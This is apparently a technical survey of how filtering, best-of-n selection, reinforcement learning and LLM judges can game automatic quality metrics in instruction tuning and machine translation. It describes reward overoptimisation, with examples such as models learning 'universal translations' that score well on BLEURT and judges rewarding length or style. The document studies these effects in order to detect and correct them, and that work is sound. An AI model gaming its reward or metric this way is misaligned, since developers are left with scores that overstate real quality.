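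The curve describes averages, and results for single prompts can be much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest selection score was "A sponge", with a selection score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher selection score (0.90) but a much lower gold score (−0.34). Of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold scores are themselves only a proxy for human judgement, and here they rank the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

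For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its own outputs, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. The paper also tested a correction for answer length, which changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

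### Repeating the selection

One round of best-of-8 can make a rare trick at most eight times as common. If the developer trains on the winners, samples again from the new model and repeats the selection, the multiplication compounds. Suppose the trick always beats every other answer, appears in a share $p$ of the model's answers, and the model imitates the winners perfectly. After $k$ rounds its share is

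$$1 - (1-p)^{8^k}.$$

A trick that starts in 0.1% of answers appears in 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Four such rounds equal a single round of best-of-4,096. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the trick spreads more slowly, but a developer who checks the outputs after the first two rounds could easily miss it.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in translation. In each round, a model generated eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences, then trained on the translation of each sentence that a quality estimation metric scored highest. In three of four settings, the selection metric kept rising while BLEURT eventually fell.

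The metric sometimes scored translations with obvious faults higher than correct ones. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84, while a version that added five rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60 and a version in German scored 4.58. Translations in the wrong language or of the wrong length were uncommon early in training, then rapidly became more common.

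The worst case was a model translating between Ukrainian and either English or Czech.

| Model | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| before the repeated selection | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| after it | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| after it, with wrong-language and wrong-length translations excluded | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET scores still rose, even though COMET compares each translation with a human reference and so should penalise text in the wrong language. This is probably because COMET is closely related to the selection metric and shares some of its weaknesses. The last row suggests that these two kinds of error caused most of the harm.

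Repeated selection doesn't always make the problem worse. With the same selection metric and language pairs but a different starting model (Llama-2-7B), He and colleagues saw BLEURT rise from 58.6 to 69.6 without excluding anything. Both models went through repeated rounds, so the number of rounds alone doesn't determine the outcome. For the problem to occur, the model must also produce errors that score well on the metric.

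Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined repetition with rising thresholds in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). They had a translation model generate a large batch of translations and trained it on those that scored above a threshold. They then raised the threshold and trained it again on the smaller set that remained. After several of these steps, the improved model generated a new batch. They selected translations using the quality estimation form of MetricX. These are its average scores for German–English.

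| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| human translations | 70.9 |
| the same, plus one unfiltered batch of the model's own translations | 71.9 |
| one batch, filtered in four steps | 77.8 |
| a second batch, filtered in three more steps | 83.1 |

The unfiltered batch serves as a control. It raised the score by only one point, so filtering accounts for most of the rise.

People rated every version of the method above the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently from the metric. The second batch added 5.3 points to the metric score in this experiment, yet human ratings were highest with one batch. Gulcehre and colleagues think the metric became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on. They also report that picking the best of 200 translations from a trained model gave the highest score possible on the metric,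 above the score of the human reference translations. At that point the score can't be used to distinguish a good translation from one that merely suits the metric.

The harm from repetition depends partly on whether the metric stays the same. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh human ratings after each of $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances from each round add up to $d$, the final quality is higher by $\beta d \log k$ than after a single run of the same total distance. Repeated filtering with BERTScore does not have this benefit, because BERTScore's errors are the same in every round.

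### Training directly on the metric

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used reinforcement learning to raise a translation model's score on BLEU, an automatic metric, and found that people hardly noticed an improvement. The evidence is weak, since the final gain was only 0.81 BLEU points and people compared translations of only 500 sentences.

Two experiments from 2021 had more encouraging results. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained models on BLEURT, and crowd workers found that the translations left out less of the meaning. Judgements of how accurately they conveyed it were mixed, and BLEU fell. BERTTune, the closest of these experiments to the restating developer's plan, fine-tuned translation models on BERTScore and slightly raised both BERTScore and BLEU. This shows that training directly on BERTScore doesn't always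 lead to gaming, at least when the gains are small.

Training on a metric can also fail completely. In 2023, Yan and colleagues trained translation models against BLEURT, and some learned to produce "universal translations", single sentences that scored well as translations of many source sentences. Filtering an ordinary pool is unlikely to have this result, because few candidates would be unrelated to their source. Training that rewards a model's own high-scoring outputs can favour an odd output that scores slightly better, and thousands of small updates can then lead the model to write sentences it would almost never have written before.

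Gulcehre and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning on the same selection metric. Reinforcement learning scored 71.6, no better than the unfiltered batch, and BLEU on the validation data dropped by nearly 8 points, whereas their filtering method left BLEU unchanged. They add that reinforcement learning quickly exploited the weaknesses of BLEU and BLEURT when these were the rewards.

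Direct training is riskier mainly because it can push the score much further. To reach the same score by best-of-n, a developer might have to sample an impractical number of candidates. But a given rise in the score is not always more harmful when it comes from direct training. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal reward-model scores, people judged the summaries about equally good. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between metric and gold scores at first but then reached a higher peak in gold score.

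Training on metrics remains common in translation research. *PEGRL* (2026), for example, includes comparison models trained on the sum of COMETKIWI and the character-overlap score chrF++. Adding an overlap score should make the crudest failures, such as translating into the wrong language, less likely, because such output shares few character sequences with the reference.

### Where one round of filtering belongs

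Since every row in this table is a form of selection, the KL divergence gives a rough way to place them on one scale.

| Selection | Divergence (nats) | What happened to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, one round | at most 1.2 | depends on the metric |
| Rehlinger's strictest threshold | 1.9 | best of the three thresholds |
| Gao's strictest web filter | at most 2.7 | worse than with milder filters |
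| Pombal and colleagues' translation filters | 4.8 | usually better, sometimes worse |
| Best-of-2,048 by ROUGE | 6.6 | past its peak |
| Best-of-8, four rounds with perfect imitation | 7.3 | a rare trick can take over |

One round of filtering is fairly mild optimisation, and sampling eight answers per prompt is at the mild end of the table. But the middle rows are not in order of harm. Pombal and colleagues kept a much smaller share of their pool than Gao did and mostly got better models, so a developer can't judge from the divergence alone whether a filter is safe.

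If a fault is already common, a single round of filtering can also cause most of the harm. In the earlier example of the restating model, one round raised the share of near-copies from 40% to 80%. If the model imitated its training data perfectly, each further round would again multiply the odds of a near-copy by six, but the share would rise only to 96% and then 99%.

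## Do quality scores for instruction data pick better answers or longer ones?

A developer who filters restatements can compare each one with the original text. Instruction data, by contrast, pairs requests with answers, and a request such as "plan a week in Switzerland" has many good answers and usually no reference answer to check against. Developers therefore ask an LLM judge to grade each example, compute a statistic from a language model's predictions, or measure the answer's length. In several experiments, the longest answers made better training data than the highest-rated ones, which raises the question of what the ratings measure.

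### The main scores

Judge ratings became popular with *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of 52,002 examples from 0 to 5. The examples came from Alpaca, a collection with answers written by an older OpenAI model. *AlpaGasus* kept the 9,229 examples (18%) that scored at least 4.5.

Other scores use a model's *loss*, the negative log-probability it gives to each token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a high value means that the text surprised the model. Some developers select for high perplexity on the theory that surprising examples teach more. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares two losses. As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, set it out, the score for a question $Q$ and answer $A$ is

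$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)},$$

where $L(A)$ is the average loss per token on the answer alone and $L(A \mid Q)$ is the same average when the model also sees the question. If the question lowers the loss from 2 to 1, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the question hardly helped, which the method treats as the sign of a hard and therefore useful example. An answer that ignores the question would also score near 1.

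Short answers tend to score higher when these statistics average the loss over tokens, and long answers when they add it up. For example, a 10-token answer with a loss of 3 per token has a higher average than a 200-token answer with a loss of 1 per token, but a lower total (30 against 200). Xia and colleagues saw both effects. Short texts tended to get very high perplexities, and the instructions that IFD chose from one large collection averaged only 42 tokens, while a score that added up the loss favoured long responses.

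### A judge at both ends

ChatGPT chose the training data for *AlpaGasus* and GPT-4, a related model, graded the results, which is a form of metric interference. If both models score confident, neatly formatted answers too highly, the filtered data will teach the fine-tuned model that style and GPT-4 will give it higher grades, even if its answers are no more accurate.

Some of the evidence for *AlpaGasus* doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. Three people compared its 13-billion-parameter version with a model trained on all of Alpaca. By majority vote, they preferred *AlpaGasus* on 63 of 160 prompts and the other model on 33, with 64 ties. Chen and colleagues also trained models on 9,000 random examples, and the models trained on filtered data scored higher than these on all four benchmarks with known answers, at both model sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the gains ranged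 from 0.2 to 1.9 points, so the filter seems to have helped a little. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, both filtered models scored about two points below the models trained on all of Alpaca.

The filter also changed the mix of tasks. It removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's weaker coding.

### Training on the longest answers

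Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, started from the premise that a model gets its knowledge in pre-training and mostly learns style from fine-tuning. On that view, the best examples resemble helpful human conversation. Shen used length as a crude stand-in for this, since people often find detailed answers more helpful. The table compares models trained on different subsets with a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts won minus the percentage lost, with GPT-4 as judge.

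| Collection and number selected | Longest answers | Highest judge ratings | Most varied instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | +46 | +10 | −11 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | +36 | +16 | +4 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | +14 | +9 | +1 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | +28 | −2 | +11 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | +25 | +16 | −2 |

Selecting data by judge ratings beat random selection in four of the five settings. Selecting by length beat random selection in all five, by a wider margin each time, and also won every direct comparison with judge ratings.

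Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, got similar results by training on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. Most of those answers had received only 3.5 from the judge, far below the *AlpaGasus* cut-off, so the *AlpaGasus* ratings were not a proxy for length. Compared with training on all of Alpaca, training on the 1,000 top-rated examples changed the model's average answer length by between −3% and +27%, depending on the base model. Training on the 1,000 longest made answers two to three times as long.

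This also complicates the loop explanation, because GPT-4 preferred the model whose training examples a related judge had rated as middling, possibly because the two judges had different tasks. A judge that grades one answer for accuracy can't give more than the top score, however detailed the answer is, while a judge that compares two accurate answers can still choose the more detailed one.

Training on the longest answers didn't always beat training on the top-rated ones. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, the longest Alpaca examples gave Mistral-7B a win rate of 7.1%, against 4.9% for the top-rated ones. With Llama-2-13B, the two were almost equal (4.8% and 4.9%). In a second collection, which probably had better answers overall, the top-rated examples were slightly ahead, at 4.3% to 4.1%.

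### Were the judges just rewarding length?

GPT-4 may be biased toward long answers, so both studies looked for evidence that didn't depend on this bias. Shen read 50 of the comparisons in which GPT-4 had preferred the model trained on long answers to the full-data model. In 33, both answers did what the prompt asked, and Shen agreed with GPT-4 that the extra detail made the winner more helpful. In four, GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. At that rate, about 12 of the model's 151 wins would be mistakes, and the remaining wins would still far outnumber its 65 losses.

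Shen's benchmark results are harder to dismiss because they include seven tasks that don't call for long answers. The model trained on the longest examples averaged 49.9 on these tasks, compared with 48.1 for the model trained on the top-rated examples and 47.9 for the one trained on random examples.

*Long Is More for Alignment* also compared answers of similar length. When prompted to write more paragraphs, the Mistral-7B model trained on all of Alpaca averaged 197 tokens per answer. GPT-4 and a second judge, PaLM-2, still preferred the model trained on long answers, whose own answers averaged 184. People told to ignore length preferred the model trained on long answers to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgements.

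In another test, GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 long training answers to improve their structure and detail. Training on the rewritten answers raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its own answers became slightly shorter. Longer answers therefore can't explain the rise, but it could come from a more polished style rather than better content.

### What judges prefer

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had four judge models grade answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and also give an overall preference. Across the models being tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

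The correlation with style may overstate how much style affects the judge's scores, because a judge that rates an answer highly for other reasons may also give it a high mark for style. Feuer and colleagues therefore also edited the best-scoring model's answers and had a judge score them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
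| As short as possible, with the facts kept | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The edits differ in size, since a judge may miss one false fact, while sarcasm runs through the whole answer. Even so, a developer who filtered data with this judge would risk keeping wrong answers in a familiar style and dropping short, correct ones.

Feuer and colleagues combined 19 benchmarks with known answers into measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, to test whether these improve along with judge scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the Magpie instruction dataset and then trained it further on preference pairs. The second step raised its judge score from 18.0 to 40.8 and its safety score from 43.9 to 48.9. Instruction following rose by 1.9 points, within the margin of error, and knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The judge score also rose and knowledge fell with two other starting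 datasets.

A judge can predict fairly well which answer people will like and still be a poor guide to how much a model knows. Among eight strong models, scores on this judge benchmark correlated at 0.81 with people's votes on the Chatbot Arena website, but only at 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. People's votes correlated at 0.68 with HELM. The judges in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may catch more factual errors.

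### Errors in the ratings themselves

A judge can also be inconsistent. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three models grade the same 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. Two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, gave a 3 to a very large share of them, while GPT-4o-mini spread its grades more widely. Some grades were plainly wrong, such as a 5 for an answer stating that Donald Trump had not been shot in 2024.

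Their method, DS², describes a judge's errors with a *score transition matrix*. Its entry

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{judge gives } j \mid \text{true score is } i)$$

is the probability that an example deserving score $i$ receives score $j$. A perfect judge would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Nobody knows the true scores, so DS² assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours, by embedding, deserve the same score. The pattern of disagreement between neighbours then makes it possible to estimate the matrix. By this estimate, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were off by a single point, and the two open models made more errors and larger ones.

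DS² then changes the scores that disagree most with their neighbours' scores, and picks examples that have high corrected scores and are unlike the rest of the data. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 10,000 examples, each chosen in a different way, and averaged its results on five benchmarks. Random selection gave 57.4 and raw GPT-4o-mini ratings gave 58.1. Adding the preference for unusual examples raised the average to 60.2, and also correcting the ratings raised it to 61.4. The preference for unusual examples seems to have helped more than the corrections.

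The neighbour assumption limits what the correction can repair. "The ferry was cancelled on Tuesday" and "The ferry was cancelled on Thursday" have very similar embeddings, even when only one is true. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can break the assumption, but expect averaging over many examples to reduce the harm. Averaging won't remove an error that neighbours share. If a judge overrates every long answer on some topic, the scores will be consistent with each other, and DS² will have no basis for changing them.

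In the same experiment, a model trained on the longest examples averaged only 50.4. Nearly all of the shortfall came from TydiQA, a set of questions in many languages, where it scored 23.0 against 61.1 for random selection. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 57.2, slightly above random selection's 56.5. Selecting by length may have left too few examples of short answers in other languages.

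### Random selection is hard to beat

The early successes came from pools of at most about 70,000 examples. Xia and colleagues tried six methods on two much larger collections, one with over a million examples, and compared each with five random samples. No method was significantly better than random selection. Their statistical test used only a few benchmark scores per method, so it could have missed small gains, but some results were clearly worse than random. Qwen2-7B scored 55.0 on school mathematics problems when trained on examples selected by total loss from the larger collection, and 81.7 to 83.5 when trained on the random samples.

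Choosing long examples beat random selection, but only for one of the two models. Xia and colleagues sorted the examples into clusters and chose long ones from each. On the larger collection, Llama-3-8B averaged 56.2 with this method, above the best random sample's 54.0. Qwen2-7B averaged 58.2, within the random samples' range of 57.0 to 59.3.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million. The table shows some of their results for Llama-2-7B. A judge scores the answers in AlpacaEval, while SQuAD questions have short answers taken from a passage. The random sample included equal numbers of examples from each data source where possible.

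| Data chosen by | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TydiQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 43.2 | 87.9 | 50.7 | 47.5 |
| Highest IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 5.6 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 36.6 |
| Similarity to the test tasks (RDS+) | 45.6 | 89.0 | 56.3 | 50.9 |

A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that IFD was a great success. Ivison and colleagues attribute the high score to IFD's preference for certain data sources, since training on text written by GPT models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores. The collapse on SQuAD may be partly due to the model giving chatty answers to questions that need only a few words.

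RDS+ did beat random selection, but it isn't a quality score. It selects training examples whose internal representations in the model resemble those of sample questions from the tasks. The results depend strongly on which sample questions are used. When the researchers selected data for Llama-3.1-8B using questions from a judge-scored chat benchmark, the AlpacaEval score rose to 84.5, against 72.4 for random sampling, but the average of the seven tests fell from 74.7 to 67.3.

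Later work supports this. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that existing methods did not beat random sampling on 2.6 million examples for models that handle both images and text, though its own method did. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, November 2026) tested five measures of difficulty, including perplexity, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and found that random selection was often best.

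Pandia and colleagues think this is because random samples cover the whole range of the data, while hard examples come from a narrow part of it. They grouped the examples into clusters and measured how much each selected subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may account for some of this, since a larger subset resembles the full data more closely and also gives the model more to learn from.

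A direct test supports their explanation. Pandia and colleagues took one example from each of many clusters, without using a quality score. This method matched or slightly beat random selection on the three question sets. On a much more varied mixture of instruction data, it beat every other method when only a small share of the data was selected.

### Response ratio

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple metrics in October 2026:

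- the total length of the prompt and answer
- the *response ratio*, which is the answer's length divided by the prompt's
- how rare the answer's words are
- how similar the prompt and answer are by sentence embedding

For each metric, the researchers sorted the examples in two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, and split each dataset into thirds with about the same number of tokens. They then trained two models on each third. Response ratio was the most reliable predictor of performance. Models trained on the third with the highest ratios predicted unseen answers best in all four combinations of model and dataset. Models trained on the third with the highest judge scores also tended to do better, but the margins of error overlapped heavily.

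Prompt–answer similarity also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle third by similarity did best. That third contained about half of the examples with the highest response ratios. When the researchers removed those examples and split the rest again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for response ratio. Much of the apparent benefit of similarity therefore seems to have come from response ratio.

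The high-ratio examples may be useful mainly because they give the model more answer text per training token, not because their answers are better. In Natural Instructions, the median answer was 9 tokens in the top third and 1 token in the rest, where many answers were labels such as "Yes" or "positive". In FLAN, the medians were 24.5 and 3. Each third had the same token budget, but that budget included the prompts. Judging by the median lengths, the top third gave the model roughly 10 to 14 times as many answer tokens to learn from.

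Necula and colleagues warn that response ratio can undervalue short answers that are correct and useful, and they advise against using any single metric as a universal filter. Their results come from one random seed and cover only the early stage of training.

### How to separate length from information

A longer answer can be better because it gives reasons, steps or exceptions that a short one leaves out. One of Pang and colleagues' human graders gave a single-sentence answer a 3 because it lacked detail, while the judge gave it a 5. A model is gaming the metric if it learns only to write longer answers, as in causal Goodhart, but not if it learns to include useful detail that makes its answers both longer and better. In a task that needs a one-word answer, extra length is a fault.

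A length-matched control would show whether a quality score adds anything beyond length. For each example the score selects, the developer draws a random one with an answer of about the same length. The two instructions should be of the same kind as well, because choosing by length also changes the tasks. In Shen's analysis of the longest Alpaca examples, most of the instructions asked the model to write, generate, create or compose something. If $T$ is a model's result on the target, the gain over plain random selection splits into two parts:

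$$T_{\text{selected}} - T_{\text{random}} = \big(T_{\text{selected}} - T_{\text{matched}}\big) + \big(T_{\text{matched}} - T_{\text{random}}\big).$$

The effect of selecting data by a quality score combines the effect of length with whatever the score adds beyond length. The tests in *Long Is More for Alignment* don't separate the two, because they matched the lengths of the finished models' answers rather than those of the training examples.

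If the second part is positive, the developer still needs to know whether information or padding produced the gain. Two more training sets would help, one with the long answers condensed without losing any facts, and one with ordinary answers padded to the length of the original long ones without adding any facts. If the condensed answers keep most of the gain, information was responsible. If the padded answers raise the judge's score but the model makes no more correct statements than before, the judge is rewarding length.

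## When is a second metric independent of the first?

The usual precaution against metric gaming is to evaluate with a metric that wasn't used for selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, uses one quality estimation metric to choose among candidate translations and five other metrics, plus human raters for English–Japanese, to grade the results. This precaution relies on the often unstated assumption that the two metrics don't make the same mistakes, although they may agree because both track quality. If a developer filters restatements by BERTScore and evaluates them with another score based on word vectors, both metrics may make the same mistakes, because "Tuesday" and "Thursday" probably have similar vectors in both.

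### The arithmetic of shared errors

Take the selection metric $s = t + e$ from before, where $t$ is quality on the target and $e$ is error, and add an evaluation metric $s' = t + e'$. Suppose everything is normally distributed and both errors are independent of $t$. If selection raises the average of $s$ by $\Delta s$, the other two averages rise by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}\,\Delta s, \qquad \Delta s' = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Cov}(e, e')}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}\,\Delta s.$$

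They differ only in the covariance of the errors. If that covariance is zero, the second metric gives the true gain on average, however noisy the metric is. This table uses the top-10% filter again, with equal variances for quality and both errors.

| Correlation between the errors | Gain in selection metric | Gain in evaluation metric | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.48 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
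| 0 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.24 |

If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second metric overstates the improvement by 50%. Ten evaluation metrics that each had this correlation with the selection metric would also average 1.86, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share with it. These figures describe the selected examples, and they apply to the trained model to the extent that it learns the errors.

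A second metric can also improve when quality has declined. In the earlier example, where the first metric's errors were negatively correlated with quality, the selected texts scored 2.83 higher on that metric but were 0.22 worse in quality. If a second metric's errors were also negatively correlated with quality, and had a correlation of 0.8 with the first metric's errors, the selected texts would score about 2.0 higher on it too.

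The correlation between two metrics isn't enough to determine whether they share errors. In the 0.5 row of the table, the metrics correlate at 0.75. A pair of more accurate metrics with independent errors would also correlate at 0.75 if each metric's error variance were a third of the variance in quality, and the second metric would then measure the gain correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires some measurement of the target itself, such as human ratings.

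Metrics are likely to share errors when they have similar designs and learn from the same human ratings. A less obvious cause is how developers choose metrics. The standard test of a translation metric compares its scores with human ratings from WMT, an annual conference that runs a contest between translation systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that this test favours metrics that put more weight on preserving meaning than on fluent wording. A large version of COMETKIWI consistently beat a version of MetricX on the standard test and lost to it on a more balanced one. If developers keep whichever metrics do best on the standard test, those metrics will tend to favour meaning over fluency.

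### Choosing translations with a metric

Pombal and colleagues define metric interference formally. A metric $\mathcal{M}$ normally scores a model's output $h(x)$ for an input $x$, often with a reference $r$, so the score is $\mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$. Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}\big(x,\, h(x; \mathcal{M}'),\, r\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}'$ is either the same metric as $\mathcal{M}$ or one that correlates with it for reasons other than quality. Interference is *direct* if $\mathcal{M}'$ is used to choose among finished outputs when the model is in use. It is *indirect* if $\mathcal{M}'$ affects the output through the model's weights $\theta$, written $h(x; \theta(\mathcal{M}'))$, as happens in data filtering and preference training. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more than indirect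 interference, and in their experiments it did.

In the experiment on the direct kind, a translation model, Tower-v2-7B, generated 20 candidates for each sentence, and MBR selection picked one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The table gives some of the English–Chinese results. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKIWI | MetricX | chrF |
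|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

The translations chosen with each metric scored highest on that metric. Choosing with COMET raised scores on three of the neural metrics and lowered the character-overlap score chrF by 3.5 points. In ordinary comparisons, a rise of more than one COMET point means people would prefer the better system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this rule overstates the improvement here.

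They then looked at individual translations. To compare against an improvement that no metric had caused, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from choosing with COMET, that share was about 63%, and for about a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, but less.

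chrF also penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference, so a drop in chrF doesn't prove that a translation got worse. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human ratings from the 2024 WMT contest and found the same distortion between COMET and the human ratings. This comparison is less controlled, because it compares GPT-4 with a Tower system that chose its output with COMET, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

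The correlation between two metrics reveals little about whether they are independent. Across ordinary translations of the same sentences, COMET correlated at 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with COMETKIWI. But when translations were selected for high COMET scores, COMETKIWI scores also rose, while chrF scores fell. A developer who had picked COMETKIWI as the most independent check because of its low correlation would have been misled. One possible reason is that COMET and chrF both use the human reference, which makes them agree on ordinary output, whereas COMET and COMETKIWI share a design and much of their training data. BLEU and chrF correlated at 0.94, so an improvement in both is hardly more evidence than an improvement in one.

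LLM judges had the same problem. When the judge model Prometheus 2 chose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, and scores from a second judge, InstructScore, also improved slightly. But COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so it is unclear which metrics were right.

### The WMT contests

In the 2024 contest, a team that included several of the same researchers entered a Tower-v2 system that chose its translations with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The organisers' automatic ranking combined large versions of MetricX and COMETKIWI rather than COMET, so using different metrics was not enough to make the evaluation independent.

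To reduce the bias in the next contest, WMT (2025) planned to have a panel of LLM judges produce the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic results might still favour systems that choose among candidates by quality estimation or MBR. The final results repeated the pattern. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, while human raters placed it well below the best systems. It was still the strongest entry in its category, smaller models with public weights, so the metrics had overrated a good system.

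WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary automatic ranking in its rules for the next contest and promised human ratings for every submitted system except obviously broken ones.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It estimates the COMET score that a translation would normally get, given its scores on other metrics.

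1. Collect translations of the test set from a system that no metric has influenced. In the main experiment this was Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics (chrF, COMETKIWI, xCOMET and MetricX).
3. For each language pair, train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other four. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
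4. Score the translations under test with the four other metrics, and use the regression's prediction in place of their actual COMET scores.
5. Average the predictions to get a score for each system.

If choosing with COMET has added two points that the other metrics don't reflect, the prediction excludes those points. But the other metrics may be inflated too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and hope that these metrics are inflated less and that combining several of them dilutes the inflation.

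The method was tested on every pair of systems in the 2024 contest that included Tower-v2. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is 1 when a metric and the human raters rank the same systems higher with the same statistical confidence. The right-hand column includes only comparisons of Tower-v2 with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score used to rank the systems | All pairs | Strong systems only |
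|---|---|---|
| COMET, which had chosen the output | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMETKIWI | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| Average of the four other metrics, rescaled | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all pairs, MINTADJUST beat unadjusted COMET by 0.0001, which is no improvement in practice. Its lead among strong systems was 0.007. It was the best method in five of the 11 language pairs, but for English–Ukrainian it scored 0.7154, below unadjusted COMET's 0.8138.

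In the other rows, replacing COMET with MetricX, COMETKIWI or xCOMET, as the usual advice recommends, made the ranking slightly less accurate. chrF, which had disagreed with COMET most clearly, was by far the least accurate at identifying the better system. A metric whose errors are very different from the selection metric's can still be a poor check if those errors are large.

The choice of metrics mattered more than the correction. When Pombal and colleagues used only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, the simple average's score rose to 0.8457 and MINTADJUST's to 0.8512. Training MINTADJUST on all the other systems in the contest raised its score to 0.8656. They found these settings by comparing many versions against the same human ratings, so the advantage may be smaller on new data.

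### Metrics that need no reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, give a reason why references might help. A metric $\mathcal{M}(x, y)$ that scores an output $y$ from the input alone can also be used to write outputs, by searching for

$$g(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y} \mathcal{M}(x, y).$$

Such a metric is therefore equivalent to a text-generating model, and evaluating with it means judging one model by another. The system that always outputs $g(x)$ is already known to be the best possible under this metric.

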